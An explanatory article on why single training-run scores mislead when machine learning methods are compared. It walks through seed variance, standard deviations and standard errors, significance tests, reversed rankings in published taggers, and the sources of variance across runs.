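# Comparing Machine Learning Methods by Score Distributions over Repeated Training Runs

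## What does the score from one training run measure?

Machine learning researchers compare methods by training models and scoring them on data held back from training. Training nearly always involves random numbers, so running the same method twice on the same data with the same settings produces two different models and usually two different scores. If researchers compare only one score per method, the method that scores higher may just have had a luckier run. In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) proposed training each method several times and comparing the resulting sets of scores.

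A *learning method* is the full procedure for producing a model. It consists of the architecture (how the network's layers fit together), the training data, the optimiser that adjusts the network, the loss function that measures its errors, and the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. A *run* is one complete training followed by an evaluation, which gives one score. Each run produces a *trained model*, a fixed set of weights, which are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. A method's *score distribution* is the spread of scores it would give over all its possible runs.

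### From data to a score

The usual experiment divides the data into three parts, as Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024) describe in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*. Researchers use the training set to determine the weights, and the development set, also called the validation set, to guide design decisions such as the choice of architecture and hyperparameters. They use the test set to compute the score they report. They should not use it for training or design decisions, because a score on data that shaped the model comes out too high. Ferrer and colleagues count the choice of random seed among those decisions, so a researcher who tries many seeds and reports the best test score has tuned on the test set.

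Random numbers enter training at several points. The weights start at random values. The program shuffles the training examples before each epoch (one full pass through the data) and updates the weights after each small batch. Many methods also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units in the network during training to prevent overfitting. Image methods often flip or crop pictures at random. All these choices come from a random number generator, and the *random seed* is the number that starts it.

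Small disturbances can grow a great deal during training. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a network twice on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. For the second run, they changed only one initial weight in the first layer, by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. After three epochs, the two networks had accuracies of 30.85% and 41.27%. By the end of training, the accuracies were 90.0% and 90.12%, but the models still differed. When Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment with other weights, the final scores varied roughly as much as they did with entirely new initial weights.

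### Trained models and learning methods

The claim "A is better than B" can be about two trained models or two learning methods. For methods, it means that A's training runs tend to produce better models than B's.

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, used two products to distinguish choosing a trained model from choosing a learning method. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains a classifier once and builds it into every machine, so it wants the most accurate trained model it can find. If a company sells a mail program whose junk filter retrains on each customer's mail, it has to pick the learning method that will do well in future training runs.

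Dietterich lists four sources of random variation: the choice of test examples, the choice of training examples, randomness inside the learning method, and wrong labels in the test data. To evaluate a trained model, a researcher needs to consider only the test data, and can judge their influence from the size of the test set. Evaluating a method also means accounting for the training data and the method's internal randomness, so Dietterich recommends running the method several times and measuring how the results vary.

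Most research papers make claims about methods, but their terminology is inconsistent. Dietterich writes about classifiers and algorithms, Reimers and Gurevych about models and learning approaches, and Ferrer and colleagues about systems and methods. In *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019) use "model" for an architecture with its initialisation scheme and "instance" for one set of trained weights, so their "model" is closer to what others call the method.

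In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish a trained model, the "artifact", from the "procedure" that made it. Thousands of papers had reported on the performance of the language model BERT, and experiments with such models often use a single released set of weights. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new copies that differed in initial weights and data order. The original scored within the range of the 25 on most tasks, but it beat all of them on one task and fell below all of them on another. They acknowledge that small differences in the training set-up may partly explain this. Still, a reader who knew only the original weights could not tell which of its scores were typical of the procedure.

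*The FID Lottery* (2026) measures both kinds of uncertainty in the Fréchet inception distance, a score for how closely generated images resemble real ones. The experiment used 25 training runs of one image generator, with ten separate batches of images from each trained model. The standard deviation of the score was 0.137 between batches from the same model and 0.438 between training runs, or 3.2 times as large. Generating more images from one model would reduce the first figure but not the second.

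### One draw from a distribution

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) treats an algorithm's performance as a random variable and each run as one draw from it. The score from a single run is then an estimate of the algorithm's typical score, and the estimate is poor if scores vary widely between runs.

Almost nobody sees a whole score distribution, but Jordan (2023) came close in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* by training one CIFAR-10 configuration 60,000 times, changing only the seed. The *mean* accuracy, the sum of the scores divided by their number, was 94.42%. The *standard deviation*, which measures how far scores typically lie from the mean, was about 0.15 percentage points. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 95% of scores lie within two standard deviations of the mean, here between 94.1% and 94.7%, but the highest and lowest scores were 1.4 points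 apart.

*Quantiles* describe the same spread without assuming a shape for the distribution. The 10% quantile is the score that one run in ten falls below. The 50% quantile is the *median*, with half the runs on either side. The mean and median differ when a few runs fail badly. Suppose five runs of method A score 89, 89, 90, 91 and 91%. The mean and median are both 90%. If one of the runs at 89% had collapsed to 69%, the mean would drop to 86% and the median would stay at 90%.

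Readers often confuse the standard deviation with the *standard error of the mean*. The standard deviation estimates how much scores vary from run to run. The original five scores differ from their mean by −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1 points, and the squares of these differences add up to 4. Dividing by the number of runs minus one (also 4) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard error estimates how far the average of the five runs is likely to lie from the average over all possible runs. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which here is 1/√5, or about 0.45 points. With twenty runs of the same method, the standard deviation would stay near 1 point, while the standard error would fall to about 0.22.

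Papers report both the standard deviation and the standard error as "±" or as error bars, and the standard error is always smaller. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, remarks that many authors choose it to make their data seem less variable. According to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, the range of one standard error either side of the mean is a 68% confidence interval in large samples but only a 58% interval with three observations. Three is a common number of runs, so a paper should state which quantity its bars show. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), for example, labels its bars as the standard deviation over three training seeds.

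The width of the distribution depends heavily on the method and the measure. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which further trained a 35-billion-parameter language model, accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three seeds, more than any change to the data or the recipe produced. Yet with all three seeds the model always reasoned in Greek, as intended, and the length of its reasoning hardly changed. In the eight runs of 1.3-billion-parameter language models presented in *Physics of Language Models* (2025), many benchmark scores varied greatly, but those on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, were fairly stable. The spread was typically small in *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), where the median gap between the best and worst of three seeds was 0.020 on a learning score from 0 to 1, across more than 3,000 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training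 configuration. A researcher cannot determine the spread from a single run, and an estimate based on someone else's method may be far off.

A run with a higher test score has not necessarily produced a better model. Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test set into two halves and picked the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points. The variance between runs in accuracy on the underlying population of images was about a twentieth of the variance on the test set. The high-scoring runs had mostly happened to get those particular test images right. This holds when standard training continues to convergence. Jordan did find real differences in quality between runs when training was short or unstable, and when the test data came from a different source than the training data.

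### The vocabulary of a comparison

Suppose five runs of a second method, B, score 90.5, 90.5, 91.5, 92.5 and 92.5%. Their mean is 91.5%, which puts B ahead by 1.5 points, and their standard deviation is again 1 point. The standard error of the lead combines the two methods' standard errors and is √(0.45² + 0.45²), or about 0.63 points. A t-test divides the lead by its standard error and measures how unusual the result is. Here it gives a p-value of 0.045. The table explains p-values and the related terms.

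| Term | Meaning | Example with methods A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The assumption under test, usually that no difference exists | A and B have the same mean score over all possible runs. |
| p-value | The probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and all other assumptions of the test are true | If A and B were equal, 4.5% of such experiments would give a lead this large relative to its standard error, in either direction. |
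| Significance level | The cut-off for the p-value, which the researcher fixes in advance | Before training, the researcher decides to declare a difference between A and B only if p is 0.05 or less. |
| False positive (type I error) | Concluding that two methods differ when they do not | B is A under another name, and the researcher announces an improvement. |
| False negative (type II error) | Failing to detect a difference that exists | B really is one point better, but p comes out at 0.30. |
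| Power | The probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size | If B is one point better and both standard deviations are 1, five runs of each method detect it about 29% of the time. |
| Confidence interval | A range from a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments | The 95% interval for B's lead runs from 0.04 to 2.96 points. |

These definitions are easy to misread, and *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misinterpretations. The worst is to read the p-value of 0.045 as a 4.5% probability that A and B are equal. The calculation assumes that they are equal, so it cannot give the probability that they are. It also assumes, among other things, that the researcher did not choose which runs to report by their scores. If the researcher had trained B twenty times and kept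 the best five runs, the p-value would be small whether or not B was better.

A large p-value does not show that two methods are equal. A test with 29% power fails to detect a real one-point advantage in about seven experiments out of ten.

The 95% intervals for two means can overlap even when the difference between the means is statistically significant. The interval for A's mean runs from about 88.8 to 91.2 and the one for B's mean from about 90.3 to 92.7, yet the test of the difference gives a p-value below 0.05. Greenland and colleagues recommend computing an interval for the difference itself. That interval is also more informative than the word "significant", since it shows that B's lead could be negligible or close to three points.

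False positives also occur in practice. Colas and colleagues compared two reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from rewards, on a simulated running robot, using five seeds for each algorithm. The t-test gave a p-value of 0.031, although the two algorithms in fact performed the same.

### Repeating a run and repeating a finding

Fixing the seed makes the generator produce the same sequence of numbers each time, so training gives the same result if other conditions also stay the same, as *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out. However, some low-level software for graphics processors performs its operations in a slightly unpredictable way because this is faster. Summers and Dinneen note that users of one such library, cuDNN, cannot seed this behaviour and can only switch it off, which reduces speed by roughly 15%. *Decoupling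 Perception from Description* (2026) reports that every main training run used base seed 42 but not the deterministic setting, so a new run on another system may end with different weights.

On a fully deterministic system, every run with seed 42 produces the same score, so a hundred runs provide no more information about the method than one. They also leave the other seeds untested, and Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, observe that there is no justification for preferring one seed to another. Giving methods A and B the same seed does not make the comparison fair either. Ferrer and colleagues explain that the same seed may affect the two resulting models very differently, so seed 42 can be lucky for A and unlucky for B.

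Bouthillier and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reproducibility. *Methods reproducibility* means that the original code gives the same results when rerun, which a fixed seed helps with. *Results reproducibility* means that a fresh implementation gives statistically similar values, and checking this requires some idea of the score distribution. *Inferential reproducibility* means that a different experimental set-up leads to the same conclusion. Methods reproducibility does not guarantee inferential reproducibility. When Bouthillier and colleagues ranked eight architectures on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the order changed greatly from one seed to the next. A study using one fixed seed could therefore have reported any of several rankings, and every reader could have reproduced it exactly. The ranking was steadier on the harder CIFAR-100 images, but they could tell only because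 they had trained each architecture repeatedly. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) similarly say in *Position* that exact computational reproducibility may be necessary for replicating a scientific conclusion but is not sufficient.

*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* checks its results both by re-evaluating a trained model and by retraining. The published model, which was trained with seed 42 and corrects faulty computer programs, produced identical programs in a second evaluation. One pass rate changed from 0.1883 to 0.1888 because the test of a single program timed out in one of the two evaluations. The second evaluation confirmed the published number. To get evidence about the method, the paper retrained both the new method and its baseline with seeds 1234 and 2025, then compared the new method's worst run with the baseline's best run.

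## How often does a comparison of single runs mislead?

In 2016, two research groups published neural networks for named-entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places and organisations in text. Lample and colleagues reported an F1 score of 90.94% on the English part of CoNLL 2003, a standard data set. Ma and Hovy reported 91.21% and concluded that their tagger was a significant improvement. F1 combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of names in the text that the tagger finds.

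A year later, Reimers and Gurevych ran both groups' code many times and changed only the seed. The ranking reversed.

| Tagger | Published score | Reruns | Lowest | Median | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 | 0.24 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 | 0.18 |

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions, gave a p-value below 0.01. The Lample tagger was also the steadier of the two.

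A single run of each tagger could still have produced either ranking. If both score distributions are normal, with the medians and standard deviations in the table, the Ma and Hovy tagger scores higher in about 28% of such comparisons. Anyone who trusts one of those results accepts a method because of a lucky run and rejects another because of an unlucky one. The mistaken rejection is probably harder to correct, because few people rerun a method that lost.

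Luck with the seed may not fully explain the published ranking. None of the 86 reruns reached the published score of 91.21%. If the published run had been one more draw from the same distribution, its chance of beating all 86 would have been 1 in 87. The published score may have been the best of several runs, or the original set-up may have differed from the released code, but the reruns are not enough to tell whether either happened.

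The two networks differ mainly in how they represent the letters of a word. Ma and Hovy used a convolutional network for this, and Lample and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step. The two designs performed comparably when Reimers and Gurevych kept everything else the same, so the published scores gave no good reason to expect a gain from the convolutional design.

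Reimers and Gurevych also drew 1,830 network configurations at random across five tasks and trained each one twice with different seeds. In English named-entity recognition, the median gap between two runs of the same configuration was 0.38 points, larger than the published lead of 0.27. The largest gap on any task was 8.2 points, between scores of 82.5% and 74.3%.

### A method compared with itself

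To count how often a comparison of single runs misleads, we need to know which method is actually better, and for two published methods nobody knows that for certain. Reimers and Gurevych (2018) therefore compared a method with itself, so any apparent difference between the two sides had to be false.

One study trained the same LSTM tagger 100,000 times on each of seven tasks. The tasks were finding names in English and German text, detecting other entities and events, and chunking, which means dividing sentences into phrases. For each task, the study assigned 50,000 of the models to "approach A" and the other 50,000 to a second approach. Both approaches used the same code, settings and computer, and only the random numbers changed.

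They then paired single models from the two sides and compared each pair with a bootstrap test at a significance level of 0.05. The bootstrap redraws the test sentences with replacement, here 10,000 times, to check whether one model's lead could be due to the choice of sentences. Approximate randomisation, another common test, gave similar results. The table shows how often they found a "significant" difference between the method and itself, for single runs and for two other ways of comparing.

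| Task | Single runs | Best of 50 runs | 25 runs per side, Welch's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 2005, entities | 28.96% | 24.86% | 4.68% |
| ACE 2005, events | 34.48% | 29.08% | 4.72% |
| CoNLL 2000, chunking | 18.36% | 15.84% | 4.60% |
| CoNLL 2003, English names | 31.02% | 21.72% | 5.18% |
| CoNLL 2003, German names | 33.20% | 25.68% | 4.83% |
| GermEval 2014, German names | 26.80% | 16.72% | 4.91% |
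| TempEval 3, events | 10.72% | 9.38% | 4.72% |

For single runs, the false positive rates range from 10.7% to 34.5%. The abstract gives a lower maximum, "up to 26%", which refers only to CoNLL 2003 and matches the German figure for the best of 50 runs.

The mistake is to conclude that a method is better because one model trained with it is better. The bootstrap test itself is not at fault. Its null hypothesis is that two *trained models* would do equally well on all text of the same kind. If every run had produced an equally good tagger, the test should have found a difference in about 5% of pairs. The much higher rates suggest that some of the taggers really were better than others. By contrast, the differences between Jordan's fully trained image classifiers mostly disappeared on new images.

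On the English names, a lead of about 0.42 points was typically enough for significance. Yet chance alone produced a gap of more than 0.83 points, about twice as large, in 5% of comparisons.

The two sides of each comparison are identical, so about half of the false positives favour each side. A researcher who announces only wins for a new method would therefore be wrong in about 15.5% of comparisons on the English names, about six times the 2.5% that the test is supposed to allow in one direction. The share of published improvements that are false also depends on how many of the new methods people test are no better than the old ones, so these percentages alone don't measure it.

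### Choosing the best run

Many researchers train a method several times and keep only the run with the highest score on the development set, which removes the runs that went badly. To test whether this prevents misleading comparisons, Reimers and Gurevych divided the models on each side of the comparison into 1,000 groups of 50, took the model with the best development score from each group, and compared the selected models on the test set.

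The false positive rate fell only to between 9.4% and 29.1%. Choosing from more runs did not help much either. On the English names, the rate levelled off at about 40 to 50 runs and was still 21.06% with 100 runs per group.

To explain this, Reimers and Gurevych split each score into two parts:

development score = true performance + development noise

test score = true performance + test noise

A model's true performance is the score it would get on all text of the relevant kind. The noise is the amount by which its score on a finite set of examples happens to differ from that. Suppose models 1 and 2 come from the same method and have equal development scores. Then any difference in true performance must exactly offset the difference in development noise:

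true performance₁ − true performance₂ = development noise₂ − development noise₁

Replacing the true performances in the difference between the test scores gives:

test score₁ − test score₂ = (development noise₂ − development noise₁) + (test noise₁ − test noise₂)

Both test noise and a real difference in quality that did not show up on the development set can make the test scores differ. A significance test on the test set accounts only for the noise.

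Their numerical example has two models of method A with development scores of 78%. Model 1 has a true performance of 80% and was unlucky by 2 points. Model 2 has a true performance of 76% and was lucky by 2 points. On the test set, model 1 gains a point by chance and scores 81%, while model 2 loses a point and scores 75%. The best model of method B scores 79%. If the researcher happens to submit model 1, A wins by 2 points. With model 2, A loses by 4. (The paper's text mistakenly describes model 1's score as lower than B's, but the argument does not depend on this.)

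Training more models does not remove the difficulty, because the model with the highest development score among 50 tends to be both good and lucky, and a larger group offers more chances of each. In the experiment, the development score was a poor guide to the test score. The rank correlation between them, which is 1 if both scores put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated, ranged from −0.017 to 0.422 across the seven tasks. On the English names, the development scores of two winners differed by less than 0.27 points in 95% of pairs, while their test scores differed by less than 0.67 points in 95% of pairs.

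Reimers and Gurevych had already found a concrete example in 2017, when they reran the Lample tagger 41 times. The run with the best development score, 94.44%, scored only 90.31% on the test set, close to the worst of all the runs. The run with the second-best development score, 94.28%, scored 91.00% on the test set. The difference in test scores was significant (p < 0.002), though both models came from the same code.

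### Is this a general proof?

Reimers and Gurevych prove that a significant difference between two selected models does not *imply* that one method is better, which a single counterexample is enough to establish. This is narrower than the result they announce, that comparing best runs cannot compare methods for any task, learning approach or significance test. Their proof does not show how often it would be wrong to conclude that one method is better, which depends on how large the noise is relative to the real difference between the methods.

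When methods are far enough apart, one run of each is sufficient. In the retraining check of *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, the gap between the mean scores of the new method and its baseline was 7.1 to 12.4 times the standard deviation between seeds, depending on the measure. Even at 7.1, a pair of single runs would give the wrong ranking less than once in a million times if scores are bell-shaped and the estimated standard deviation is about right. That estimate is rough because it comes from only three runs per method, but it would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the conclusion. The researchers could not have known how safe a single comparison was until they had trained the extra seeds.

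The derivation also assumes that a model has the same true performance on development and test data, which is doubtful for the English names. The Lample tagger's best development run scored about 4 points lower on the test set than on the development set, while its test scores varied by less than 1 point over all 41 runs. The development text was probably easier, and a model that does slightly better on easy text may not do better on harder text. The equations still hold if the noise terms include such differences, but then having too few examples is not the only source of noise. Reimers and Gurevych recommend a development set about as large as the test set, but adding more text that differs from the test text would not remove these differences.

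Even with a perfect development set, comparing best runs is different from comparing typical runs. Take two methods that both average 90%, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.4 points. If the scores are normally distributed and selection is perfect, the best of 50 runs will average 90.45% for the first and 90.90% for the second. The best score also depends on the number of runs. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a team that trains 50 models will get a best score that averages about a third of a point higher than that of a team that trains five models by the same method. The best of 50 may be the right thing to compare for Dietterich's instrument maker, who builds the same trained classifier into every machine, but it is misleading as evidence of what the method usually produces.

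The false positive rates come from one network design and seven text-tagging tasks, each with a fixed split of the data. Critics such as Bethard also object that varying only the random seed gives a sample from the wrong distribution. The rates are good evidence that false positives can be common, but they are not estimates for machine learning as a whole.

### What repeated runs change

With 25 runs per side, Reimers and Gurevych got false positive rates close to the 5% expected at their significance level. Welch's test, which compares the two means, found a significant difference in 4.60% to 5.18% of comparisons. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences between paired scores, found one in 4.67% to 5.03%. The experiment could not measure how often these tests miss real differences, because there were no real differences between the two sides.

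Repeated runs help because good and bad luck partly cancel in an average. Reimers and Gurevych measured how large a gap between the two identical sides chance exceeds only 5% of the time:

| Runs averaged per side | English names | ACE 2005, events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 4.32 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 2.41 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 1.93 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 1.39 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.97 |

The gaps are in percentage points. Like the standard error, they are roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. For English names, 0.83 divided by √10 is 0.26, which matches the measured value. Using ten runs instead of one therefore cuts the gap to less than a third, but going from ten runs to twenty removes only another 0.08 points.

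The first row also follows from the standard deviation. When scores are bell-shaped, two single runs of one method differ by more than 2.77 standard deviations in 5% of pairs. This factor is 1.96, the cutoff for the outer 5% of a bell curve, multiplied by √2 because both runs vary. A gap of 0.83 points therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.30. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) uses the same factor for the performance gap between groups of speakers in speech models. One measure of the gap between ethnic groups had a standard deviation of 0.108 across six seeds, so two systems trained once each must differ by more than 0.30 on this measure to exceed the variation between seeds. According to the paper, six runs give such thresholds only to an order of magnitude.

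By the same arithmetic, single runs can easily hide a real improvement. Suppose a new tagger for English names is better than an existing one by 0.3 points, a respectable advance by 2016 standards, and both methods' scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 across runs. If each method is run once, the worse one scores higher 24% of the time. If significance requires a lead of 0.42 points, the better method achieves it in about 39% of comparisons and the worse method in about 4%. With ten runs of each, the worse method has the higher mean only about 1% of the time.

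### One algorithm that looked like two

Reinforcement learning researchers often average a few runs, but these averages can also mislead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran the TRPO algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average score during training. The two curves looked as though they came from different algorithms.

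The paper reports a t-value of −9.09 and a p-value of 0.0016 for the difference. These figures cannot come from one ordinary t-test, because with five runs per group that t-value gives a p-value of about 0.00002. The caption describes the result as an average over all of training, so Henderson and colleagues presumably ran a test at many points along the curves and averaged the results. An average of p-values is not the p-value of any single test, so the 0.0016 should not be read as the probability of a gap this large arising by chance.

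How the runs were split also matters. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, so putting the five best in one group and the five worst in the other always gives a p-value of 1/126, or about 0.008, in a rank test, whichever algorithm produced them. According to the supplement, the split was random. The supplement also shows split runs of a second algorithm, DDPG, and results on a second simulated robot. The demonstration is therefore fair, but a few random splits can only show that such a gap is possible.

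Colas and colleagues measured how often a test finds a difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs and tested them as if they came from different algorithms. With five runs per group, Welch's test wrongly found a difference slightly more than 5% of the time, and a test based on bootstrap confidence intervals did so about 10% of the time. Comparing five runs per group with a suitable test is therefore much safer than the curves of Henderson and colleagues might suggest.

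This holds only if researchers report all their runs. Henderson and colleagues listed how many runs seven reinforcement learning papers had used. Two of the papers had averaged only their best runs, the top five in one and the top two or three in the other.

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also found that comparing a system with itself once is not enough. Xu and colleagues examined a statistic that counts the mathematics problems a language model can solve only after training. They evaluated an untrained model twice, drawing 128 answers to each problem each time. Of the 25 problems that the model never solved in the first evaluation, the statistic counted 7 as newly solved in the second. Each of the seven had only one correct answer, so requiring two reduced the count to zero and seemed to fix the problem. But across 110 comparisons between evaluations of the same untrained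 model, the stricter rule still counted 5.8% of the unsolved problems as newly solved.

### Reversals in recent work

Extra seeds still change conclusions, even though training costs far more now than it did for the taggers of 2017. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) tested systems that learn from their own errors in detecting faked medical images. The best single result was 87.0. Two more seeds of the same configuration gave 76.5 and 74.5. The three runs averaged 79.3, which was statistically indistinguishable from a control that did no learning. The highest of many single results is especially likely to be lucky, because researchers single it out for being high.

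In the language model experiments of Xu and colleagues, one seed would have reversed the ranking of two self-training methods. They measured how many problems a model lost the ability to solve for each one it gained. For one method, which trains a model on the answers that most of its own attempts agree on, this ratio ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 across seeds. Depending on the seed, the method could therefore appear to add more ability than it destroyed or to destroy more than it added. Running the extra seeds cost $282.

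The seed can change which method leads on one measure but not on another. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for language models, with a new variant on competition mathematics problems. In the accuracy of a single answer, the variant led by 1.0 point with the seed of the main experiment but trailed by 0.1 and 0.5 points with two other seeds. When a problem counted as solved if any of 256 answers was correct, the variant led with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. One run of each method would therefore have ranked them reliably only on the second measure.

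We cannot estimate a rate from these cases, because papers are more likely to discuss their seeds when the seeds made a difference. The cases do show how much work a misleading score can waste. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the team spent several weeks treating a disappointing accuracy score as a fault in the Greek training data, and built five more data sets to correct it, none of which helped. The team then retrained one configuration with new seeds and discovered the 7.7-point spread, which came from one low run of the three. In that run, the model failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others.

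*ufakzeka-1* (2026) reports that three seeds of one recipe for a small Turkish language model scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 for helpfulness. These scores span almost the full range of 75 to 82 seen across the last fourteen saved models from all recipes. The developers now train three seeds in each round and no longer interpret differences of one point.

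## What should vary from one run to the next?

Reimers and Gurevych changed only the random seed when they reran the two published name taggers. They kept the training sentences, test sentences and hyperparameters the same, so the scores apply only to one configuration of each tagger on one division of the data. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the variation that such reruns leave out. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that comparing methods by varying only the seed is risky.

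### The sources of variation

A score depends on many choices that could just as well have turned out differently. Bouthillier and colleagues encountered these in their experiments:

| Source | What differs between runs |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | The random numbers at which the weights start |
| Data order | The sequence of the training examples and their grouping into batches |
| Dropout | The units that the program switches off at each step |
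| Augmentation | The random flips, crops and other changes to the training examples |
| Choice of data | The examples that go into the training, validation and test sets |
| Hyperparameter search | The settings that the search tries and the one it picks |
| Hardware and software | Tiny rounding differences |

A computer rounds the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains that the result depends on the order in which they combine the partial sums. Bouthillier and colleagues got different results from the same code on different models of graphics processor and with different versions of PyTorch. They tried but failed to make one of their training programs fully repeatable.

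Papers differ in which sources of randomness the seed controls, so readers can interpret "± over three seeds" only if they know what the seed controlled. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), which trains models on images and text, the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but not the shuffling of the data, so all three runs of each configuration used the same data order. In *LODESTAR* (2026), a paper on question answering, the three runs differed only in how the program grouped and ordered the training questions.

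*LODESTAR* also repeated one run with the same seed and the same training file. The two scores differed by 0.0010, while the standard deviation between data seeds was 0.0054. This is only weak evidence that hardware noise is small, because two independent runs would score that close together about 10% of the time.

Some methods have no internal randomness. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) trained two kinds of classifier with up to 100 seeds on nearly 2,000 data sets. One of them, logistic regression, gave the same score with every seed because its loss function has a single lowest point. For such a method, only a change in the data or the settings can produce a distribution of scores.

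### How much each source contributes

Bouthillier and colleagues used five tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 images, outlining objects in photographs, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one text implies another, and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to molecules of the immune system. For each source of randomness within training, they trained with 200 seeds and held the other sources fixed. To vary the data, they used the bootstrap, drawing training examples with replacement from the pooled data and testing on examples that were not drawn.

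Resampling the data contributed the most variance. The initial weights generally contributed less than half as much, about the same as the data order. That is still not negligible, because a source with half the variance has a standard deviation 71% as large.

They studied hyperparameter search separately, running each of three common search methods 20 times with a budget of up to 200 trial settings per search. Differences in the settings that the repeated searches picked caused, on average, about as much variance as the initial weights did.

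The large effect of the data seems to come mainly from the test set. If a model has a true accuracy of p and its errors are independent, its score on n test examples has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 90% accuracy and 1,000 test examples, that is 0.95 percentage points. On the three classification tasks that Bouthillier and colleagues checked, this formula came close to the spread they saw when they resampled the data. A larger test set would therefore considerably reduce the variation from this source, and might change how the sources rank.

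In the two language tasks, the figures for initial weights do not include variation from pretraining. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT model, and only the small classifier on top received new initial weights. Bouthillier and colleagues did not repeat the pretraining because it required too much computation.

Varying several sources together can also produce little more spread than varying one. Jordan gave the initial weights, data order and augmentation of a CIFAR-10 network separate seeds and trained it 4,000 times in each condition. After 64 epochs, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, and varying all three sources gave 0.160. In a long training run, any one source is enough to produce the full spread because small differences grow, as Summers and Dinneen had found. When Jordan multiplied a single initial weight by 1.001, the altered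 and unaltered networks gave different predictions on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds.

After only one epoch, however, varying a single source gave 25 to 40% less variance than varying all three. The error bars in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* may therefore be too narrow if its training was similarly short.

In language model pretraining too, changing either the initial weights or the data order seems to produce about as much variation as changing both. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained 300-million-parameter models five times in each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 with new initial weights, 0.0072 with a new data order and 0.0082 with both. If the two sources had contributed independently, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Five runs determine a standard deviation only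 to within about a third, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with Jordan's much larger experiment. *Physics of Language Models* also found that benchmark scores still varied substantially when the data order stayed fixed.

Repeating the random selection of pretraining data can change scores as much as changing the training seed. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compared ways of selecting web text for language models and repeated the random selections with three seeds. The standard deviation between selections was at most 0.56 points, similar to that between training seeds. For one 3.33-billion-parameter model, it was 0.45 points between selections and 0.09 between training seeds, but these are rough estimates from three seeds each. The ranking of the selection methods was the same with every selection seed.

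### The ideal estimator and the cheap one

Bouthillier and colleagues define an *ideal estimator* of a method's mean score, in which everything varies from one run to the next. For each run, the researcher draws a new data split, repeats the whole hyperparameter search, trains a model with the settings it finds, and scores the model. With 100 runs and 200 trial settings per search, this means training about 20,000 models.

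Their faster estimator searches for hyperparameters once and uses the same settings in every run, so it needs only about 300 trainings in this example. In their experiments, 100 runs took 21 hours with this estimator and 1,070 hours with the ideal one.

The saving has a hidden cost. If the single search happened to find unusually good settings, all 100 scores are too high together, and averaging does not remove the error. The variance of the mean is:

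variance of the mean = V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρ × V

Here k is the number of runs, V is the variance of a single score, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two runs that results from their sharing the fixed choices. If the whole experiment were repeated many times with a new hyperparameter search each time, the scores would all come out high in some repetitions and all low in others.

If ρ is 0, the variance of the mean is V/k, as for independent runs. If ρ is 0.5, 100 runs give:

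V/100 + (99/100) × 0.5 × V = 0.505V

If V is the variance of a single run's score, the mean of two independent runs has variance 0.5V, so the mean of these 100 correlated runs is only about as precise as the mean of two independent ones. More runs would hardly help, because the variance of the mean stays above ρV, where ρ is the correlation between runs, however many runs are averaged. With a correlation of 0.1, the mean of 100 runs would be about as precise as the mean of nine independent ones.

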